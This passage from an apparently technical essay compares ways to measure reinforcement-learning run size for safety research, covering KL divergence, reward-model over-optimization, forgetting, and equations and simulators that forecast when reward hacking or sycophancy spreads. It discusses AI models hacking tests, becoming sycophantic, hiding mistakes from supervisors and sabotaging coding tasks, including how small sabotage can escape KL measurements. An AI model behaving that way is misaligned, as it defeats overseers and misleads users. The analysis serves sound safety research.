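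But a small adapter may also be sufficient because the change that RL makes is compact, however much information the training signal carries. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained rank-32 adapters to imitate RL-trained models on 100 problems. The adapters changed less than 0.5% of the parameters and matched the RL-trained models' accuracy on two math tests. Imitation gives feedback on every token, so the adapters received far more information than 100 pass-or-fail rewards could provide, yet what they learned still fit in them. Adapter results support Ord's conclusion that RL adds little information, but they can't confirm his figure for an episode.

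### Short tasks and frontier agents

Frontier runs increasingly train agents on long tasks, while most small safety studies use short ones. Run A, the invented university experiment described earlier, had 204,800 episodes of 2,000 tokens each. An agent run that spent the same 410 million tokens on million-token tasks would have only 410 episodes. If 56% of Run A's groups of eight were informative, as on Bay and Yearick's math problems, it would have about 14,000 informative groups. If the agent run used groups of four and 16% were informative, as in *SpeechGym*, it would have 16. Matching the two runs by episodes instead would give the agent run 500 times as many tokens as Run A.

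Theory offers some support for matching by episodes. Hilton and colleagues showed that gradient noise comes partly from the task itself and partly from not knowing which action earned the reward. The second part grows in proportion to the delay before the reward. A larger batch can average out the extra noise, so the number of actions needed should grow roughly in proportion to the delay, as it did in their digit-recognition task. If the delay is about the length of an episode, the number of episodes needed stays roughly constant and the number of tokens grows with task length.

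The digit task was unusually simple because each digit was independent of the last and the model had nothing to explore. Wei and colleagues' simulated robot gave a result less favorable to long episodes. Its noise scale, measured in episodes, rose 28-fold when episodes became 40 times as long. Neither experiment used a language model. On this evidence, a million-token episode may be worth about as much training as a short one, or considerably less, but probably not 500 times as much.

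A token ratio may therefore greatly exaggerate how much more RL has changed a frontier agent than a model in a small study. The gap in episodes can still be large. Beam's main run had over 100 million episodes, almost 500 times as many as Run A, although the ratio of informative groups could be larger or smaller.

Short tasks would not substitute for long ones even if the two were perfectly matched in informative groups. An agent can learn to hide a mistake from a supervisor only in tasks that include a supervisor and leave time for mistakes, and arithmetic problems do not provide that opportunity, however many are used. Frontier runs also mix the two kinds of task, so a single total can hide how much training came from each. For example, ten million math episodes of 2,000 tokens each use 20 billion tokens in total, as do 20,000 agent episodes of a million tokens each. In a run that combined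 them, the agent tasks would make up half the tokens but only 0.2% of the episodes. A safety researcher would therefore need separate counts for each kind of task to know how much training could have affected the agent's behavior.

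## Does KL divergence show how far training has gone?

Unlike the other four units, KL divergence measures an outcome of training, so it can distinguish runs in which models responded differently to the same training, such as Tabacof and Joglekar's two negotiation runs. It is also the horizontal axis on graphs in an influential line of reward hacking research that began in 2022.

### Defining and estimating KL

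For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is

KL(trained ‖ base) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

The sum runs over every possible response y. P(y) is the probability that the trained policy produces y, and Q(y) is the probability that the base policy does. The divergence is zero if the two policies assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Researchers usually report the average over a set of prompts.

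Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The base policy gives each half the time, and the trained policy gives A 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.37 nats.

A real language model has too many possible responses to add up, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual method. The trained policy writes some responses, both policies supply the probability of each one, and the researcher averages ln(P ÷ Q). The estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the example, each A contributes 0.59 and each B contributes −1.61, so a sample of three As and two Bs gives −0.29, although the true value cannot be negative. About 8% of samples of five would contain two or more Bs.

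Many training programs average r − 1 − ln r instead, where r = Q ÷ P. This estimator has the same mean and is never negative, but Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unlimited. They recommend calculating the exact divergence at each position in a sampled response and adding up the results, which is possible because both models have already computed probabilities for every possible next token. This estimate is never noisier than the simple average, and it was the steadiest in their tests on a small model trained to write positive movie reviews.

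The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KL at each token position, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Both this total and the average per token are called KL, so a plot labeled only "KL" could show either. A policy that differs from its base by an average of 0.01 nats per token has a whole-response KL of 20 nats if its answers are 2,000 tokens long and 200 nats if they are 20,000 tokens long. If answers lengthen during a run, the whole-response figure can rise tenfold while the per-token figure stays flat.

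### Prompts, direction and base policy

Training can change a policy much more on some prompts than on others, so the measured KL depends on which prompts are used. If training changes the responses to 1% of prompts by 14 nats and leaves the rest alone, the average is 0.14 nats, but a researcher who measured only the affected prompts would report 14. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures KL on prompts from the task being trained, while *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses prompts from older tasks that the model is supposed to retain. For a safety study, KL on math prompts may be a poor measure of how much the policy has changed on requests for dangerous information.

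KL divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. In the two-answer example, KL(base ‖ trained) is 0.51 nats, while KL(trained ‖ base) is 0.37. The gap can be much larger. If the base policy includes a warning in 1% of its responses and the trained policy never does, KL(trained ‖ base) is only 0.01 nats, but KL(base ‖ trained) is infinite because the trained policy gives zero probability to responses the base policy sometimes writes. Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice KL(base ‖ trained) would be large but finite. Training software can log KL(trained ‖ base) with little extra computation because the episodes already come from the trained policy, whereas KL(base ‖ trained) requires new responses from the base policy.

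KL divergence also depends on the choice of starting point. Lambert notes that the reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier RL checkpoint. The divergences of successive stages don't add up to the total. If two stages each move the policy by 5 nats, the total could be zero if the second undoes the first, or around 20 if both push in the same direction, because KL grows with the square of a small change. Even outsiders who have both models may not be measuring the RL run, because published weights can come from merging several trained versions, as Beam's do.

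### Over-optimization of reward models

In RL from human feedback, the reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Since its scores approximate what people want, a policy optimized hard enough against them can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens.

Having people judge enough responses would have cost too much, so the researchers at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model, which was not used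 directly to train the policy.

They optimized in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the base policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favorite. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change which responses come out, and its KL follows from n alone:

KL(best-of-n) = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score can move a policy 10 nats from its base without any training. Let u be the share of all possible responses that score lower than a given response. For one random response, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the value u is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. KL is the average logarithm of that factor over these best responses, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1 ÷ n, so KL is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. This gives 5.9 nats for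 the best of 1,000 responses and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d = √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They set the base policy's score to zero and fitted one curve to each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at *e* times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak. The researchers point out that the RL formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

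The fits were good. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results well up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. In RL, the same α worked for every proxy, while β fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy let the policy move further from its starting point before its answers got worse.

KL worked well as an axis within each method but poorly for comparing them. RL took far more KL than best-of-n both to reach the same gold score and to over-optimize. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. They give two reasons, both of which apply to safety behaviors. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without adding reward. It can also change its behavior substantially through a small, targeted shift that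 adds little KL. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL.

Within a single RL run, KL may add less information than it seems to. In these experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, so √KL grew roughly in proportion to steps. Plotting such a run against √KL or steps would give curves of nearly the same shape. KL is more useful for comparing runs with different settings.

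### Preference training and preference data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar curves without RL. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on pairs of better and worse responses, with no separate reward model. The team used three of them to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. For each algorithm, they tried seven settings of the parameter that controls how far the policy may drift, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

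The share of wins rose with KL and then fell. In runs that allowed the most drift, it peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 RL formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL, the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The data therefore support using √KL as the axis more strongly than they support either formula.

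A 2026 theory explains where the square root could come from and adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K nats chooses among them, guided by M comparisons. For any positive number t, its gain in true reward can be at most K ÷ t + t × σ² ÷ 2. The value of t that makes this limit tightest gives σ × √(2K). A similar argument limits what the policy can learn from the comparisons, and together they give

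gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second term is 13.3 nats, and in this model more KL than that can't raise the limit any further. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the predicted growth with √(ln M) (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though growth with ln M fitted nearly as well (0.990). Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates RL with a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy. If the theory also holds for trained policies, 10 nats could be past the peak for a university's reward model but well before the peak for a developer with far more preference data. Two runs with the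 same KL would then differ in how over-optimized they are.

### KL and forgetting

KL may also predict how much a model forgets. Forgetting matters for safety because a model can lose behaviors such as refusals and honesty when it trains on something else. Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce fixed answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, with dozens of combinations of settings, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same score on the new task, RL had damaged the old abilities much less than SFT had.

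They attribute the difference to KL(base ‖ trained), measured on prompts from the new task. In a toy experiment, a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones and gradually forgot how to recognize clothing. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it, which counts against units such as learning-rate-weighted steps. They also built a set of labels that solved the digit task with the least possible KL, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

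In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variance, compared with 96% in the toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy measurements and say that the relationship is untested at frontier scale. Lambert quotes the 96% figure as if it applied to RL and SFT generally.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting in a separate test. It trained two small models on three tasks using GRPO, ordinary SFT, and "Self-SFT", which uses correct answers the model itself wrote before training. Across all the runs, the correlation was 0.52, with some striking exceptions.

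| Model and training | KL(base ‖ trained) | Drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT on MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO on MMLU | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT on MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, SFT on MMLU | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |

Much of the correlation seems to come from the contrast between RL and SFT. In the six GRPO runs, KL ranged from 0.4 to 70.6, but the drops all lay between −0.6 and 1.6 points and showed no clear relation to KL. These runs are the relevant evidence for a safety researcher comparing one RL run with another, but six small runs are hardly enough to settle whether KL and the drops are related within RL.

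RL might also cause more forgetting on harder tests. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that earlier studies used old benchmarks that models may have seen in pretraining. On newer, less familiar tasks, RL also caused serious forgetting, which the paper attributes to drift in the model's behavior on previously learned tasks. If that is right, a researcher who worries about refusals should measure KL on prompts that call for refusals, even if the run trains only on code.

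### Models of different sizes

We can use KL to apply results from small runs to frontier runs only if the same KL means roughly the same thing in models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues found some support for this. Their policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The number of steps would have matched the two policies less well, because the larger one had moved less from its starting point after the same number of steps. But this was a brief comparison of only two sizes.

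Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, covered a wider range. They used GRPO to make Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model safer, then fine-tuned each on grade-school math problems. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and whether they used LoRA. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at a KL of around 0.3 nats per token in every model, regardless of size. Safety also declined as KL grew, but larger models kept more of it at a given KL.

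*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against a common scale. Çağatan and Akgün trained the same three Pythia sizes on the same summarization task, using RL with a bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at KL levels where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not. They conclude that how much KL is safe depends on the model.

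It would be odd for the middle size to be the most fragile, and chance may have played a part, since Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once. But the 2.8B model failed at all six strengths of the bonus, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the result. Rafailov and colleagues had found a more regular pattern in these models, in which the smallest reached much higher KL under the same settings and over-optimized almost at once.

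There is also a theoretical reason to expect differences. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges on the always-correct policy that is closest to the base policy. If the conditions allow any mixture of responses, this policy simply discards the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. If the base policy is right with probability p, every remaining answer becomes 1 ÷ p times as likely, so

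KL(trained ‖ base) = ln(1 ÷ p)

A small model that starts with a 10% success rate would need a KL divergence of 2.3 nats to reach 100%, while a frontier model that starts at 90% would need only 0.11. At equal KL, the two would be at very different stages of learning the task.

### A dangerous change of 0.14 nats

KL adds up every change in the policy, whether or not it matters for safety. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of its coding tasks before training and 10% afterwards, and nothing else about its responses changes. The KL divergence is

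0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.99) = 0.14 nats

Spread over 2,000 tokens, this is 0.00007 nats per token. If style changes from the same run added another 20 nats, the sabotage would make up less than 1% of the total.

Sampling noise would probably hide the sabotage's effect on the KL divergence as well. If the log ratios of the two policies' probabilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 nats, their standard deviation is about 6.3. An estimate from 100 responses would then have a standard error of 0.63 nats, over four times the effect of the sabotage. The researcher would need about 2,000 responses to reduce the error to the size of the effect, and the total KL divergence still wouldn't show which behavior had changed.

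Harmless changes can produce a much larger KL than the sabotage does. If the base policy opens 1% of its answers with a certain phrase and the trained policy opens all of them that way, the KL is 4.6 nats, about 32 times that of the sabotage. Small preferences also add up. If a model used to pick evenly between two spellings or synonyms and now picks one of them 99% of the time, each choice adds 0.64 nats, so thirty independent choices add 19 nats.

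| Change in the share of responses | KL(trained ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 50% to 99% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 1% to 100% | 4.6 | Infinite |
| One in a million to 50% | 6.2 | 0.69 |

Length is one simple feature that can account for much of the change. Rafailov and colleagues found that a summary's length predicted the log ratio between the trained and base policies much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. The same KL may therefore reflect mostly a preference for length in a small model and other changes in a larger one.

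The figures in the table are minimums, since any further change in the responses can only add KL. KL therefore has one reliable use in safety work, which is to put an upper limit on how common a behavior could have become. If the true whole-response KL on a set of prompts is no more than 0.14 nats, a behavior that started at 1% on those prompts can't have risen much above 10%. This limit loosens quickly as KL grows. At 20 nats, any behavior that the base policy showed more than about once in 500 million responses could now appear in every response.

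### Runs with and without a KL penalty

A recipe with a KL penalty trains the policy on

reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under this objective can't be more than 1 ÷ λ nats from the reference model, because the penalty would then exceed anything it could gain. With λ = 0.05, the coefficient in *Retaining by Doing*, the limit is 20 nats. A penalty of ordinary strength therefore leaves room for nearly any change in behavior.

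Training "with a KL penalty" can also mean quite different things. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of estimating the penalty. They also compared subtracting the estimate from the reward with adding it directly to the loss. They worked out how each version affects the gradient when the policy trains only on its own fresh responses, then trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on math.

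| Estimate of KL | Where it goes | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(P ÷ Q) | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| ln(P ÷ Q) | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| r − 1 − ln r | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| r − 1 − ln r | Loss | Biased | Stable |

In the second version, the penalty does not hold the policy back on average, even though λ is set to a nonzero value. GRPO popularized the fourth version. The first version produced better models than the biased versions did, both on math and on science questions from outside the training data.

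Evidence on what the penalty achieves is mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL. Çağatan and Akgün found that their fragile 2.8B model failed at some learning rates without a KL penalty, but with one it stayed stable at a rate at least ten times as high.

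The KL penalty seems to matter less for forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and their RL runs still stayed closer to the base policy than SFT did. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports no large drop in performance on a series of visual tasks when the penalty was removed from GRPO. These results are consistent with the claim that KL predicts forgetting, because a policy can stay close to its base without a penalty.

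### An outcome on the horizontal axis

KL is itself a result of training, so plotting a behavior against it can hide the effect of a safety measure. Suppose a stricter grader halves the rate of reward hacking after 1,000 steps and also leaves the policy closer to the base model. On a KL plot, both runs may follow the same curve, with the stricter run ending at a lower KL. A reader could conclude that the grader made no difference, even though the resulting model hacks half as often. The penalty in the 2022 experiments likewise had no visible effect on the gold score at equal KL, yet it kept the policy from moving as far.

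The behavior being studied can also raise KL. If a model hacks its tests by writing long, unusual code that the base policy almost never wrote, every hack adds KL. Among runs with the same number of episodes, those that happen to hack more will then have higher KL, and a plot of hacking against KL will slope upward even though none of the runs had more training.

A KL penalty distorts the KL axis further. In the well-tuned penalized runs that Çağatan and Akgün describe, KL grows quickly at first and then slowly, so most of the later checkpoints crowd together at the right-hand edge of a KL plot. A behavior that rises steadily over the second half of the run therefore appears to jump, while a plot against episodes would show the gradual rise.

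KL is hardest to use for a run that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI could have measured the KL of the smaller runs it carried out in August 2026, but it would have had to forecast the KL of the larger run it had put on hold from steps or some other input. If KL grew with the square of the number of steps, as it did in the 2022 experiments without a penalty, doubling the steps would quadruple it, but with a penalty it might barely rise.

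## Can selection pressure on a behavior replace run size?

Each of the five units gives a run a single size, whichever behavior a researcher is studying. But the same run can make a model much more likely to hack its tests while barely changing how it handles dangerous requests. Several research groups have therefore proposed predicting each behavior separately, from how often it appears before training and how strongly it correlates with reward. The correlation with reward determines the selection pressure on the behavior.

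In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, RL favors a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that training reinforces, and the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was beforehand. The model is qualitative, so a researcher needs a quantitative version to compare runs.

### The Price equation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) adapts an equation from evolutionary biology. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait, such as tail length, changes from one generation to the next. In the paper's version, the population is all the responses a policy could write.

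Let s be a response's score for some trait, for example 1 if the response is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. The trait level T is the average of s over the policy's responses. A training step multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω:

ω = probability after the step ÷ probability before it

After the step, each response counts ω times as much as before, so the new trait level is the old policy's average of ω × s. The change is

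ΔT = mean(ω × s) − mean(s)

Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω is 1. Multiplying the last term by that average changes nothing and gives

ΔT = mean(ω × s) − mean(ω) × mean(s) = Cov(ω, s)

The change in a trait's frequency over a training step is the covariance between ω, the factor by which the step scales a response's probability, and s, which is 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait becomes more common if the step scales up responses that have it more than responses that lack it. Suppose 10% of responses are sycophantic and a step makes them 1.2 times as likely on average. The mean of ω × s is then 0.12, and subtracting the original 0.10 gives a covariance of 0.02, so sycophancy rises by 2 percentage points. If only 0.1% of responses were sycophantic, the same factor would add just 0.02 points.

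The full equation has a second term for cases where the score of an unchanged response changes during training. This can happen when a researcher measures a trait from the model's internal activity. For traits visible in the text, such as sycophancy, the term is zero because the same response gets the same score whichever checkpoint produced it.

The derivation holds even if the reward function does not include the trait. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of reward. They then attached a trait that was more common among good actions in some versions and among bad actions in others. With the same reward function, 2,000 GRPO updates made the trait more common in the first case and less common in the second, an effect they call hitchhiking.

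### Sycophancy that the reward never mentions

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions with eight responses to each, for a total of 12,800 episodes per run.

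The researchers measured sycophancy with 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. By the end of training, the models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect.

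All these runs had the same number of steps and episodes, and the models answered with a single letter. Plotting the results by steps or episodes would put models that follow almost every wrong hint at the same position on the axis as models that ignore wrong hints. The link between following hints and earning reward can explain this difference in behavior, but run size can't.

That link depends on the model as well as on the hints. Following a hint pays when the hint is right more often than the model is:

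reward advantage of following hints ≈ hint accuracy − the model's own accuracy

Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so a weak model gains nothing by following hints that are right 25% of the time but gains a lot by following hints that are right 50% of the time. A model that could solve 95% of the problems unaided would lose reward by following even the best hints in this experiment. By this reasoning, the same training that made the small model more sycophantic could make a larger one less so.

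The covariance matched the measured change closely, with an average final difference below 0.033 in every condition. But because the equation follows from definitions, the experiment tested only whether a sample of responses gives a good estimate of the covariance. Calculating ω requires the updated policy. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for changes that have occurred and doesn't forecast them. A forecast needs an extra assumption about what ω will be.

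### Reflection AI's forecasting equation

Reflection AI supplies such an assumption in its report on Beam. It uses a version of the replicator equation, another tool from evolutionary biology, to forecast from the fine-tuned checkpoint how RL will change a model:

dL/dt ≈ 2 × κη × g × π × (1 − π)

- π is the behavior rate and L is its log-odds, so the left side is the change in log-odds per step.
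- g is the reward advantage, the average reward of episodes with the behavior minus the average reward of episodes without it.
- κη is a learning constant, which Reflection AI fits on one run. It absorbs settings such as the learning rate and batch size.
- 2 × π × (1 − π) is the chance that two episodes picked at random differ in the behavior.

The last term is there because training can reinforce a behavior only by comparing episodes that have it with episodes that lack it. Two random episodes differ in whether they have the behavior half the time if the behavior rate is 50%, but only 2% of the time if it is 1%.

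The equation is exact for the simplest possible policy, which has two options and one adjustable number for each. The average reward is π × r₁ + (1 − π) × r₀, where r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards of the two options. Its slope with respect to L is g × π × (1 − π). A step up the slope raises the first option's number in proportion to this slope and lowers the second's by the same amount. L is the difference between the two numbers, so it changes by twice that amount. A language model has billions of shared weights instead of two separate numbers, and the constant κ has to represent their combined effect on L.

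Pooling data across problems can give a misleading value of g, because GRPO compares answers only within a group. Suppose half the training problems are easy and half are hard. Honest attempts pass 90% of the time on easy problems and 5% on hard ones. The model hacks only on hard problems, in 1% of its attempts, and those hacks pass 40% of the time. Across all problems, honest attempts pass about 48% of the time, which is more often than hacks do. But on the hard problems, hacks pass 35 percentage points more often than honest attempts. A researcher who pooled the data would expect hacking to die out, but GRPO would reinforce it.

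### Why a steady push can look sudden

If g stays constant, the equation has an exact solution. Let o be the odds, π ÷ (1 − π), and define

F(π) = 2 × ln(o) + o − 1 ÷ o

The number of steps needed to go from one rate to another is then

steps = (F(final rate) − F(starting rate)) ÷ (2 × κη × g)

F is −1,012.8 at 0.1%, −108.2 at 1%, −13.3 at 10% and 0 at 50%. Going from 1% to 10% takes 94.9 units, while going from 10% to 50% takes 13.3, about a seventh as many. Reaching 10% takes about ten times as long from 0.1% as from 1%. The table shows the same calculation in steps, for an invented run in which going from 1% to 10% takes 1,000 steps.

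| Behavior rate reached | Step, starting from 1% | Step, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 9,530 |
| 2% | 540 | 10,070 |
| 5% | 880 | 10,410 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,530 |
| 50% | 1,140 | 10,670 |
| 90% | 1,280 | 10,810 |

Plotted against training steps, the second column would look flat for almost the whole run and then rise sharply. At step 5,000, nearly half the steps needed to reach a rate of 50%, the model would show the behavior in only 0.19% of episodes. Only the rate changes in the equation, but an observer might suppose that the model had discovered something around step 10,000 or that the training tasks had changed. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the effects of a model's starting point.

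Two equal runs can also produce very different results if the models' starting rates differ. After 2,000 steps, the model that started at 1% would show the behavior in about 99% of episodes, and the one that started at 0.1% would show it in 0.12%. Someone comparing the two might conclude that the second model was resistant to this kind of training, when the only difference was its lower starting rate.

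This curve still bends when plotted in log-odds. Going from 1% to 10% raises log-odds by 2.4 and going from 10% to 50% raises them by 2.2, but the second takes a seventh of the time. In the textbook replicator equation, however, log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, so a start at 0.1% takes only about twice as long to reach 10% as a start at 1%. Bayesian updating, to which Redwood Research likens its model, works this way too. The tenfold delay comes from the factor π × (1 − π), so a forecast for a rare behavior is reliable only if that factor is correct.

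GRPO gives some reason to expect the longer delay. When a behavior's rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of groups of eight responses that contain it falls almost tenfold, from 7.7% to 0.8%, so early growth should be roughly proportional to the rate. Starting otherwise identical runs at several known rates would test this.

A behavior that is rare before RL can become common during training. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that reward-seeking can still dominate after training from a lower starting probability if the RL tasks are more diverse. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it does not is nearly a straight line when starting probability and task diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales. Diversity plausibly helps because reasoning about the grader can earn reward on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one task earns it only there. Frontier runs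 cover many more kinds of task than most small safety studies, so they might select for reward-seeking more strongly even with the same number of episodes.

In the solution, steps and the reward advantage g appear only as a product, so doubling g has the same effect as doubling the steps. Selection pressure determines how much each step affects a particular behavior, but it can't replace run size altogether.

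### Forecasting reward and forecasting hacks

Across 318 runs, Reflection AI's approach predicted reward gains with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling alone, which is the share of problems the model can solve at least once in k attempts before RL. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures account for 62% and 21% of the variation, respectively. Reward gains evidently depend on both whether the model can produce good answers and how fast training picks them out.

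That result is about reward, so it only indirectly supports using the same equation to forecast misbehavior. If hacking adds an average of 0.5 to an episode's reward and spreads from 0.1% to 1% of episodes, the average reward across all episodes rises by less than 0.005. A forecast could predict reward very accurately and still miss the tenfold increase in hacking. To test a misbehavior forecast, researchers have to count the misbehavior in runs they didn't use to fit the equation.

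Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran a test of this kind in *SimHack*, using a different model of training. They collected 325 RL runs, totaling over 19.3 million episodes, on programming problems in environments with one of two known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the episodes contained a hack.

The onset depended on more than the starting rate. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more before training took much longer to reach 50%. The onset also varied with problem order, episodes per prompt and learning rate, and between repeated runs of the same recipe. These results count against forecasts based only on starting rates, but they are compatible with Reflection AI's equation, in which a larger g or κη can offset a lower starting rate.

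An average can also hide where a behavior starts. A hacking rate of 1% could come from hacking 1% of the time on every problem, or 50% of the time on one problem in 50 and never on the rest. In the second case, training can strongly reinforce the hack from the first step, and it may then spread to other problems.

SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, therefore stores a separate set of probabilities for each problem: the chances that an episode will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each simulated step, it draws episodes from those probabilities and updates the probabilities based on what it drew. One part of the update amplifies or suppresses existing tendencies, and another adds new ones. Outcomes on one problem can also affect the others. The researchers fit the update rule to real runs, so they don't have to assume a formula such as π × (1 − π).

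They fitted the simulator on 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to forecast eight unseen recipes for a model with 4 billion. They had trained the larger model ten times on each recipe. As a baseline, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five.

| Prediction from | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes | Loss for early onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
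| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 | 0.079 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.083 |

SimHack predicted the typical onset better than five real runs did, probably because onset varies too much between repeats for five runs to give a good estimate. It was only slightly better at predicting the 20th percentile (last column), the point by which a fifth of runs have started hacking. A safety team that wants to stop a run before hacking starts would care most about the 20th percentile.

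The forecasts were also good enough to help delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to search for a safer order of the same problems, and real runs with that order went 96.6% longer before hacking took over. They also found that ordering the problems from easy to hard makes hacking worse.

This is some of the best evidence that a forecast of misbehavior can carry over from a small model to a larger one. But the larger model, at 4 billion parameters, is less than seven times the size of the smaller one. Both also trained on problems from the same pool, with loopholes and a hack detector that the researchers had prepared, whereas a frontier run could contain loopholes that no one has found.

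### When the reward advantage changes

The calculations above held g constant, but it probably changes during training. If honest attempts pass 10% of the time and hacks pass 90%, hacking has an advantage of 0.8. Once the model has learned to pass 80% honestly, the advantage is 0.1, and each step favors hacking only an eighth as much. The outcome therefore depends on whether hacking spreads before honest skill improves, and that depends partly on which was more common at the start. The same reasoning may explain the effect of problem order in SimHack. If the hard problems come last, honest attempts start failing again, and the advantage of hacking rises again.

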